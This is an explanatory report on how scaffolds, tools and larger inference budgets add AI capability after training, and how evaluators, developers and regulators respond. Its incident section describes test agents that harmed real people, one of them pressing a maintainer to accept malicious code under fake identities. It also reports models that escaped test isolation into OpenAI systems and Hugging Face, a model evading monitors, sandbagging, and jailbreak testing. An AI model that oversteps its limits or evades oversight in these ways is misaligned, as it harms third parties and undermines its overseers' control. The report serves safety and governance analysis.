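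Some details suggest why AI didn't help more. On the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Beginners are bad at checking this kind of advice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to do the physical steps.

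The trial isolates the effect of access to AI models but not of a scaffold. Participants typed questions and uploaded photographs, and the trial did not test an agent that could run laboratory software for them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate what models could add with further scaffolding and tools.

### Novices at a computer

AI helped much more when the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest set. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single task.

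People's accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a large gain of roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Vaccaro and colleagues' measure of uplift, performance with AI divided by performance without it, was about 5.4 for these novices.

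The study also tested the AI working alone, the third group that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, and it often did better than the people using it. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%, so the novices got only about half of the performance the model could reach alone.

The people using models scored 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21% for the best model alone. The models had to answer in one go, whereas the people could search the web, compare several models and return to a question. The people may therefore have been doing what a scaffold does. However, a few had found the exam's questions posted online, which could also explain some of their advantage.

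Participants with AI could use several models and Gemini Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. No group had the models without this agent, so the study cannot isolate its effect.

Both trials used models from about mid-2025, but their results cannot be compared directly because the people and tasks were different. The results fit the idea that AI helps most with knowledge and least with manual skill. Both trials probably understate how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would help. Neither trial gave AI to experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and need less help with lab work.

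### Agents that run laboratory tools

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that researchers used to sort AI's biological risks into two groups. Chatbots could "raise the floor" by making knowledge available to novices, while specialised biological models could "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design something more dangerous. Agents blur this distinction because a general model that writes code can now operate the specialised models.

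These specialised tools have been hard to use. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, notes that users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical results. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) says that products such as Claude Code and Codex let a researcher give general directions and leave much of this work to the agent. It also says that some companies' policies are slowing public access to agents with biological tools.

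Researchers have been connecting language models to scientific tools since at least 2023, when the research systems ChemCrow and Coscientist linked GPT-4 to chemistry software and laboratory equipment. Newer tests use stronger models and compare them with people. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models an agent scaffold with programming tools and, for some tasks, web search. The three tasks were to design pieces of DNA that fit together, write instructions for a liquid-handling robot, and get past the safety screening of DNA orders.

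The human experts had relevant degrees or equivalent experience, and worked without AI for up to five hours per task. They averaged 33% on the design task, 22% on the screening task and 20% on the robot task. Every model beat the median expert on every task it attempted, and some scored 100% on the design or robot task. The tasks also required programming, and people in a real laboratory can divide the work, so the experts' low scores don't mean they were bad biologists. The models did worst on the screening task, which has no published procedure, and several of the newest models refused it.

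Liu and colleagues then tried the robot task in a real laboratory with o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model wrote the instructions, and a person ran them and passed back any error messages. All three experiments assembled the DNA correctly. Three successes are encouraging but leave the success rate very uncertain, since a method that works only 40% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 6% of the time.

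The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this was because it didn't always use the simulator to check its work, whereas in the laboratory a person kept returning errors until the instructions ran. This is some evidence that the feedback loop matters, but in the laboratory the model also had photographs of the equipment and the supplier's instructions, which may also have helped. The main benchmark tests the model and tools together.

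RAND's results are more mixed. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models. Many scored around 80% when asked which program performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. In two case studies, agents could operate biological design software, but most could not do so consistently. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working without supervision.

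More biological detail in the request did not reliably help, which suggests that biological knowledge was not always the main obstacle and that an expert can't easily predict what an agent needs to be told. Lee and colleagues used two scaffolds for the case studies, so the findings depend less on one design. But every agent had tools, so these tests don't measure how much the tools helped.

Another RAND study, which again tested models with their tools, covered the step from a computer design to physical DNA. ThinkTankWeekly's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) summarises how eight models designed DNA segments, worked with a small DNA-making machine and wrote laboratory instructions. Performance varied, but every model produced biologically coherent designs "in some attempts". How useful these designs are depends on whether the user can tell which ones are coherent.

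Direct comparisons of a model with and without a scaffold are rare. One appears in a footnote to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the model for OpenAI. On a test of rare specialist knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol's rounded score was 68% both with and without the Codex scaffold, about nine points higher than that of the previous model, GPT-5.5.

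This is expected for questions that depend mainly on knowledge, but it is weak evidence about tasks that require running software. On those tasks, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol could rebuild published biological AI tools from their papers, recovering 82% of the original performance on average. SecureBio's staff also reported that the model gave experts meaningful help, though the staff still had to supply judgement and perspective themselves. That assessment had no control group, so it is an informed opinion about how much the model helps people rather than a measurement.

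The evidence on chemistry is harder to isolate. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) treats chemical and biological tests as one category when it compares reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The argument about feedback applies to chemistry too, since an agent can plan a reaction on a computer but a person or machine has to carry it out. The size of any human uplift in chemistry could still be quite different from that in biology, and the trials of novices in biology don't measure it.

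### Proteins designed by a general model

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and many medicines work by binding to a particular protein in the body. Designing new binders has been a job for specialised AI. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and code. The table shows the laboratory results reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news article.

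| Type of design | Number tested | Number that bound the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The first row is the hardest test, because the model started from the target alone. In the other two rows, it altered proteins that already had a suitable structure. At an 11% success rate, a laboratory has to make and test about nine designs to find one that binds, which a drug company can afford. This rate is lower than the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

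This first experiment doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 or its coding tools contributed on their own. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, but specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Without that filter, a smaller share of the tested candidates might have bound. The experiment also didn't test GPT-6.2 without code, so it can't show how much running programs helped.

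On a computer-scored benchmark, OpenAI's newest internal model met the design requirements 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A general model may therefore soon do this part of the work without specialised software, although the benchmark doesn't show whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

All of this is evidence of ability, not of harm. Binding to a target is a routine aim of medical research, and a protein that binds in a test may do nothing useful or dangerous in a body. OpenAI's experiments also relied on a laboratory to make and test the proteins, so they don't show what a novice could do with the same model.

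### Automated phishing

The sender of a phishing email tries to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving away information. The sender gets fairly quick feedback, but a person who has spotted one fake email may distrust the next, so the task is only partly resettable. As with the hacking campaigns of 2026, the sender can make up for this by trying many different people.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested automated spear phishing on 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, randomly divided into four groups. For two of the groups, an AI agent looked up public information about each person, and a model used it to write them phishing messages.

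| Email | Share who clicked the link |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written automatically by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people per group, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 70%, so "on par with human experts" is a loose description. The difference from ordinary spam is too large to be chance, but both AI groups received emails prepared with the research agent, so it combines the effects of the model, the research and the personal details. To isolate the agent's effect, the researchers would have needed a group that received emails from the same model without the agent.

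The volunteers had also signed up expecting marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click, and clicking doesn't necessarily lead to a financial loss. The models date from 2024, so better models have probably surpassed this early result.

The agent may have helped mainly by lowering the cost of phishing. The human experts wrote one email that suited everyone in their group, which works for 25 people at similar institutions but not for thousands of people in different circumstances. The agent found accurate and useful information on 88% of its targets without a human doing the search. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences.

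Models can also help defenders detect phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 15%, which would make a filter unusable.

### Persuasion, one method at a time

The best evidence on the effects of individual methods comes from research on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with those of people who had no such conversation. The large sample let them vary one thing at a time.

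| Change | Average added effect, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Using personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |

Choosing among replies is best-of-n selection. At each turn, a second model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This is an inference-time method because the weights of the model that wrote the replies stayed the same, though Hackenburg and colleagues call it post-training because they had to train the second model. The study isolates the method's effect.

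The open models' gain of 2.3 points was equivalent to roughly 20 times more training compute, since each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points among models with the same conversational training. With this method, a small Llama model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained less, possibly because their replies were more alike, so there were fewer distinct options to choose from.

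Personal information helped little, adding at most one point however it was used. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the phishing result, because knowing where someone works can make a fake email believable but may not improve an argument about taxes. Participants also provided the information themselves, so the study didn't test how useful it is for an agent to look people up.

The more persuasive versions were systematically less accurate. Models changed more minds when they made more factual claims, and the methods that encouraged this also produced more false ones. That inaccuracy would not deter someone committing fraud. But moving an opinion a few points in a nine-minute chat is very different from persuading someone to hand over their savings, and neither this study nor the phishing one measured money lost.

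## How should risk assessments and laws allow for ability added after training?

Before releasing a model, developers test it with the scaffold and token budget they have at the time, and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. Later users may have a better scaffold or more money. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, took over AISI's simulated company network only when its token budget was large enough. A risk assessment therefore has to allow for ability that nobody has brought out yet. Lawmakers must also decide which models need an assessment. The EU and California do this mainly by the amount of computation used in training, which doesn't change when a scaffold improves.

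### How large should the margin be?

In 2024, METR suggested adding a safety margin to the results of dangerous-capability tests. The margin would cover improvements made by the developer before the next round of tests, or by reckless or malicious outsiders, who might have stolen the weights. To roughly estimate its size, METR tried to improve the performance of agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

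On 195 moderately easy tasks, METR's simplest agent scored about 5% with the raw version of GPT-4 and 30% with a version that OpenAI had trained further. METR then tried to improve the scaffold. Its best version, which had more tools and at every step generated eight possible actions and took the one a reward model rated highest, raised the score only to 38%. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders will not easily make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

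The scores of 30% and 38% each had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true gain from the scaffold could be anywhere from about zero to about 16 points. This matters for anyone setting a safety margin. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if

measured score + margin ≥ 50%,

and its best agent scores 40%. With a margin of 8 points the model passes, and with 16 it doesn't. A cautious company would use the top of the range.

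The result also comes from an older model. GPT-4's scores had stopped rising by 500,000 tokens, whereas recent models still improve on hacking tasks after tens of millions. In the tests described earlier, larger budgets helped a lot with research mathematics but hardly at all with medical questions. A company would therefore need a separate margin for each ability, and would have to remeasure it for each generation of models.

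### What developers promise to test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. It defines two danger levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for hacking, and for AI research. OpenAI's testers are supposed to approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of the model, using the strongest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could. The company still treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

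The danger levels cover models that use tools. The Critical level for hacking can apply to "a tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. So a low score on a test without tools would not show whether a model has reached that level.

The policy is less definite about what happens after release. OpenAI has to reconsider a model when it significantly changes how it offers that model, for example by adding major features or allowing fine-tuning. This requirement doesn't cover scaffolds that other people build. For those, OpenAI promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and repeat its assessments "as needed", with no fixed trigger.

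Other companies have tried fixed intervals. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from the same year, set a goal of one after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. An interval is easy for outsiders to check but can be too slow. For example, attackers adopted the ARTEX framework within weeks of its release.

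OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit California's AI law and the EU's code of practice. The company writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This follows from treating elicitation as a lower bound on ability, because a low score then can't rule out a crossing unless someone also argues that better elicitation would not close the gap.

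For example, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its model Astra. It began to require monitoring whenever anyone inside the company ran Astra with tools. On 1 September, after more tests, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, stating that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". Acting early gave OpenAI more than three weeks of extra protection, though one case can't show how often the same caution would be unnecessary.

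Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra's results and a break-in by OpenAI's own test agents.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI spells out what the AI Act requires of the most advanced models. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that developers who follow the code have to account for inference compute. The code also includes scaffolding and tools among the things evaluators should adjust.

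Readers cannot tell from any of this how hard a particular evaluator tried. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of success against inference compute, with the settings that produced it, and comparing models over the same range of budgets. The settings matter because a curve can flatten for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a limit on the number of turns or poor handling of a long history. OpenAI's governance framework already has a place for such a record. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might stop being valid. One of the most useful things to record there would be that the score was still rising when testing reached its limit, for example at 50 million tokens.

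### How much effort is enough?

Testing this way takes money and time, and time is the bigger difficulty. Five long attempts at each of AISI's hacking tasks cost about $3,600 per model, which looks modest. But GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took almost two days, and somebody has to build the scaffold, repair faulty tasks and read what the agents did. A company that wants to release a model next week may not want to wait.

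Testing also has no natural stopping point, because if each doubling of the budget adds a few points, an evaluator can always find more ability by spending more. But an assessment only has to cover what a plausible attacker could do. Suppose the attackers a company is worried about could spend $1,000 on one target. If efficiency improves about threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, then a year from now $1,000 will buy what costs $3,000 today, and in two years it will buy what costs $9,000 today. A test meant to remain valid for two years should therefore allow about $9,000 per target. This is a minimum, because attackers may also have better scaffolds by then.

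*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a December 2024 paper, raises a harder objection. To show that a model adds no risk of misuse, evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, which the paper calls extremely challenging in practice. If the weights are public or have leaked, attackers have much the same means as evaluators. Outsiders also far outnumber evaluators. If 300 groups work on scaffolds after a release, and each has an independent 1% chance of finding a major improvement that the evaluators missed, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

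I think this objection defeats the idea that a test before release can prove a model safe. Elicitation is still useful, because evaluators don't need to match the best outsider if they add a margin and test again later. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can tighten its safeguards after discovering the problem. The developer can't do that with open weights, so the margin has to be larger from the start.

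Evaluators switch off safeguards that ordinary users face because ability and protection are separate questions, though critics may also say this makes the tests unrealistic. OpenAI's framework has one report on what a model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, and an assessor needs both. If the safeguards stayed on, a failure could mean that the model lacked the ability or that it had refused, and a later trick for avoiding refusals would make the result worthless. The criticism is fair when a test gives the agent something no attacker would have, which may be true of the accidental extra access in Zero Energy.

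More effort also won't help if the model deliberately performs badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. For that case, OpenAI proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or using a conservative upper estimate of the model's true ability.

### Tests that reached real people

Strong elicitation means giving a capable agent a hard goal, tools and plenty of time, with its safeguards reduced. If the test environment isn't secure, this set-up can do real damage, as two organisations found in July 2026.

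On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

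AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These numbers are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. This is a safety problem and also a measurement problem, since a success rate means little if one attempt can help the next.

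AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. The access let them download tools as a human attacker would, and AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to exceed its limits to solve the task, but agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where the instructions were correct. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI still can't say when the main agent understood that its actions were real.

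According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reports that the models compromised four services in total. Security experts told Alspach that ordinary restrictions on internet access may no longer be enough, and that the strongest models may need completely sealed-off test environments.

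AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was able to resume most testing around the start of October. By then it had tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and new rules for designing them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. When OpenAI published it in August, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

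OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. That would add about $2 to a $10 run, which is small beside the cost of an incident. In August, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, outlines newer safeguards at each stage from research to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that outline, adds that training now takes place offline, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The automatic stop may be the more important change, because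 under the August rules raising an alert and deciding whether to pause could take an hour.

Australian government guidance from November on the same kind of testing, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises evaluators to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, to give it few permissions and short-lived credentials, and to practise shutting it down. It also warns against relying only on prompts or on the model's own safeguards. AISI's experience supports that warning. Telling the agent not to contact real people might have helped, but containment shouldn't depend on the agent obeying that instruction.

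These precautions can make an agent look less capable than it would be in the hands of an attacker, who has the whole internet. AISI's response is to build fine-grained network controls and make staff justify internet access each time. Access used to be the default for some hacking tests. Isolation can also make a result more accurate. Liu and Han had to cut off network access in their coding tests because agents were looking up the published fixes.

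### Training compute as a legal trigger

Regulators can't run expensive tests on every model, so they use training compute as a cheap way to decide which ones deserve attention. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with at least 10^25 operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication), which it classes as posing systemic risk. California's law uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a revenue test for companies.

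A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.

Training Google's largest PaLM model, which has 540 billion weights, on 780 billion tokens took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU threshold. The threshold is attractive largely because a developer can calculate this figure before training begins. It also excludes the great majority of models.

Ord argues that inference scaling weakens this approach, because a model below the line can perform like one above it. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. The size of this effect depends on how much training compute the extra inference can replace. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that ten times more inference compute can help as much as 3 to 10 times more training compute. The table applies that range to his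 example.

| Training increase that matches ten times more inference | The 10^24 model, with 10,000 times more inference, performs like one trained with |
| --- | --- |
| 3 times | 8 × 10^25 operations |
| 5.6 times (implied by Ord's example) | 10^27 operations |
| 10 times | 10^28 operations |

At the low end, the model performs like one above the EU threshold but just below California's, and at the high end like one a hundred times over California's. Ord's example also assumes that extra inference keeps helping up to a 10,000-fold increase, and he acknowledges that gains often level off after a few factors of ten. The example is therefore most plausible for tasks with a good verifier, including much of hacking.

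The danger is greatest where an attacker needs only a few successes. If an ability requires 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. This is an obstacle to someone running a mass fraud, but not to someone who wants to break into one company. For the same reason, Ord thinks that inference scaling makes stolen or open weights somewhat less valuable to people who want to use them widely, but could increase the risk from people who have only a few harmful tasks to carry out.

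Adding ability through inference also makes computing harder to supervise. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, but inference can be spread over many data centres and providers. Ord expects export controls on chips, monitoring of data centres and checks on their customers to become less effective.

Even so, Ord does not conclude that governments should drop the thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute can use long runs too, and the most capable systems will probably still be among them. The hacking tests support this, since newer models improved results on The Last Ones much more than a larger budget did. A rule that picks out the leading models will therefore still catch most of the strongest agents, though training compute is not the only reason newer models are better.

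### Why not simply count inference?

Adding inference compute to the legal total would not account for ability added after training. Producing or reading one token takes very roughly 2 operations per weight, so a run of 100 million tokens on a model the size of the largest PaLM would take about 10^20 operations, or one hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. Such a run could determine whether an agent completes an attack, yet it would hardly change the total. Adding up the inference of all users would produce a much larger number, but it would measure how widely the model is used.

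Inference during training is different because its results can end up in the weights. Ord describes a cycle that DeepMind used in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system. The developer lets a model search through many possible moves, which makes it play better, then trains it to choose the better move without searching, and repeats the cycle with the improved model. By the end, much of the ability that first came from search had become part of the model. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, its rating was 3,055, which is about the level of a top professional.

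Developers of language models do something similar when they train a new model on the best output of an older one. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. An ability that is rare today because it requires a long search and a lot of compute may therefore need little compute in the next model.

This kind of inference counts towards the EU threshold. But Ord points out that the threshold leads to oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market, so a company could make its best models much more capable without anyone outside knowing. The Hugging Face break-in showed that this gap matters, because the agents were running in an internal test and the harm came before any release. OpenAI writes that its governance framework applies to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal ones that might get around human oversight.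 In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) noted that risks now appear earlier, during development. AISI wants to help set good practice for that stage but is not trying to make it compulsory.

### Better triggers

Ord discusses adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models that developers train specifically to use a lot of inference compute. This would cover the model in his example, but he worries that it would make a clear threshold less clear. It might also do little more than lower the general threshold, because nearly all leading models now reason at length. And it could miss a model that runs for a long time using a scaffold someone else built.

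Regulators could instead judge a model by what it can do when tested with a large inference budget. Article 51 of the AI Act already lets the EU's AI Office classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities. According to Ord, California's present law does not allow this.

Testing ability directly is better in principle, but a model's legal classification would then depend on how well the tester elicited its abilities. Two laboratories could test the same model and classify it differently because one used a better scaffold. A developer that wanted to avoid extra duties would have a reason to put less effort into the test. A workable rule would have to set a minimum testing budget, require a competent scaffold, and make the developer report whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. It would also need a way to choose which models to test, which could still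 be training compute, perhaps with a lower threshold than today's.

Regulators could also apply rules to whole companies. Ord thinks the lack of information about internal models may strengthen the case for this. He suggests requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them soon. Such rules could cover unreleased models and the scaffolds a developer builds for itself. They would probably miss a small firm that builds a powerful scaffold around other companies' models, as AISLE does for finding software flaws.

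One gap remains, and OpenAI's own policy has it too. When somebody publishes a much better scaffold, neither a compute threshold nor a one-off capability test would prompt a new assessment, because the developer has not changed the model or how it is offered. A law could require a new assessment whenever public evidence shows that a new scaffold or a larger budget has substantially raised what a released model can do. For a hosted model, the developer could respond with stronger safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a new assessment could only warn people about it.

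## Who should have access to the strongest combinations of model and tools?

When a model runs on its developer's servers, every request passes through the developer, even if somebody else wrote the scaffold, so the developer can keep restricting the model after release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best case for judging such restrictions. OpenAI began releasing it in stages in September 2026, two days after confirming that its hacking ability was Critical, the company's highest danger level. The public version refuses most offensive hacking work, while security professionals whom OpenAI has checked can get less restricted versions. Giving stronger abilities or looser safeguards only to users who have passed a check is called tiered access.

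### What a provider can control

A provider has five main controls, and they differ in how well they work on a scaffold that a user has built.

| Control | Example | Effect on a user's own scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may use the model | An identity check before looser access | Full, because every call needs an account |
| What the model refuses | Training, plus classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) | Applies to every call, but one call may reveal little about the whole task |
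| Which tools it gets | A web browser or code interpreter | Covers only tools that the provider supplies |
| How much it may run | A weekly allowance | Covers tokens, but not programs on the user's computers |
| Monitoring across conversations | Looking for an attack spread over many requests | Depends on knowing which requests belong together |

Tools are the hardest to control. The model only outputs a tool call, and in a user's scaffold, the user's own computer runs it. The provider can stop responding to the user's requests, but it can't remove the user's access to the tool. The provider usually sees the tool's results, because the scaffold puts them into the next prompt, but it may never see the notes the scaffold stores, the other models the scaffold calls, or how the scaffold chooses among attempts.

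According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI assesses risk over a whole operation because harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful project. Its misuse monitors read more of the surrounding context for accounts it considers high-risk. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can also label each request with the end user it came from. OpenAI needs that label to act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

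Another monitor looks for signs that the agent itself is exceeding its instructions, and can pause it. When requests from users' own software carry no lasting identifier, the monitor can send an alert but can't reconstruct or pause the run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers tell it to, partly because it controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

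A token limit would in principle stop some attacks. For example, no model completed AISI's cyber range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. But an agent repairing a large program may need just as many, so a general cap would mostly affect legitimate users. OpenAI instead blocks users outside its trusted-access programme from using agents to hunt for vulnerabilities at scale or to build exploits that link several flaws. Long runs at least give a provider more time to notice a problem.

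### What OpenAI rated as Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The company's summary assumes "the right tools and access", so the rating describes a model together with its tools.

OpenAI's expert tests had the same premise. Astra ran in the standard Codex scaffold, with web access, common security-research tools and up to 64 sub-agents. Experts watched for safety problems but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then realised their copy lacked some of the protections in the released version, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack. Astra also broke through an operating system's defences within 12 hours.

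These tests included no runs without the tools or sub-agents, so they don't show how much the scaffold added. But the scaffold was a product OpenAI's customers already used. Withholding it would have protected nobody, so OpenAI had to restrict what the model would agree to do.

### The public version of Astra

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Between the two dates, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got Astra first, with paying customers and outside developers to follow within days. Even those organisations began with the full safeguards, and only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. According to Android Central's *OpenAI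 launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the launch version allowed defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but blocked exploit creation.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests were jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Automated attackers had written them to beat earlier GPT models, which partly explains Sol's low score. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. Astra must have refused at least 83% of these, even if it refused all the others. OpenAI ran the test with its production classifiers switched off, so the complete system should let fewer requests through.

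A high refusal rate gives limited protection if failed attempts have no consequences. Suppose each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of getting an answer. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 59%. If the provider instead has a 50% chance of closing the account after each failure, the chance of ever succeeding is only about 16%, by the formula for tasks that can't be reset. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows why refusals work better when backed by account checks. A ban does little to stop someone who can open another account in a minute. OpenAI can also move a suspicious account to a stricter setting, in which Astra refuses most dual-use security requests.

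The company expected these safeguards to disrupt users more than it ultimately wants, and warned that its monitors might stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks unrelated to security. When the monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops. People with their own scaffolds and long-running agents will therefore probably notice the safeguards most.

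### Daybreak

OpenAI began working around this problem for defenders in February 2026, when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. It offered $10 million in credits. It still barred trusted users from testing systems without permission, creating malware or stealing data. In April, the company added more access levels for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) gives the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

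The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider effort for cyber defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models without the classifiers that block much security work. Daybreak Red offers models with extra training for security tasks, which also makes them refuse less often. The table shows how many requests of three kinds the general-purpose models complete.

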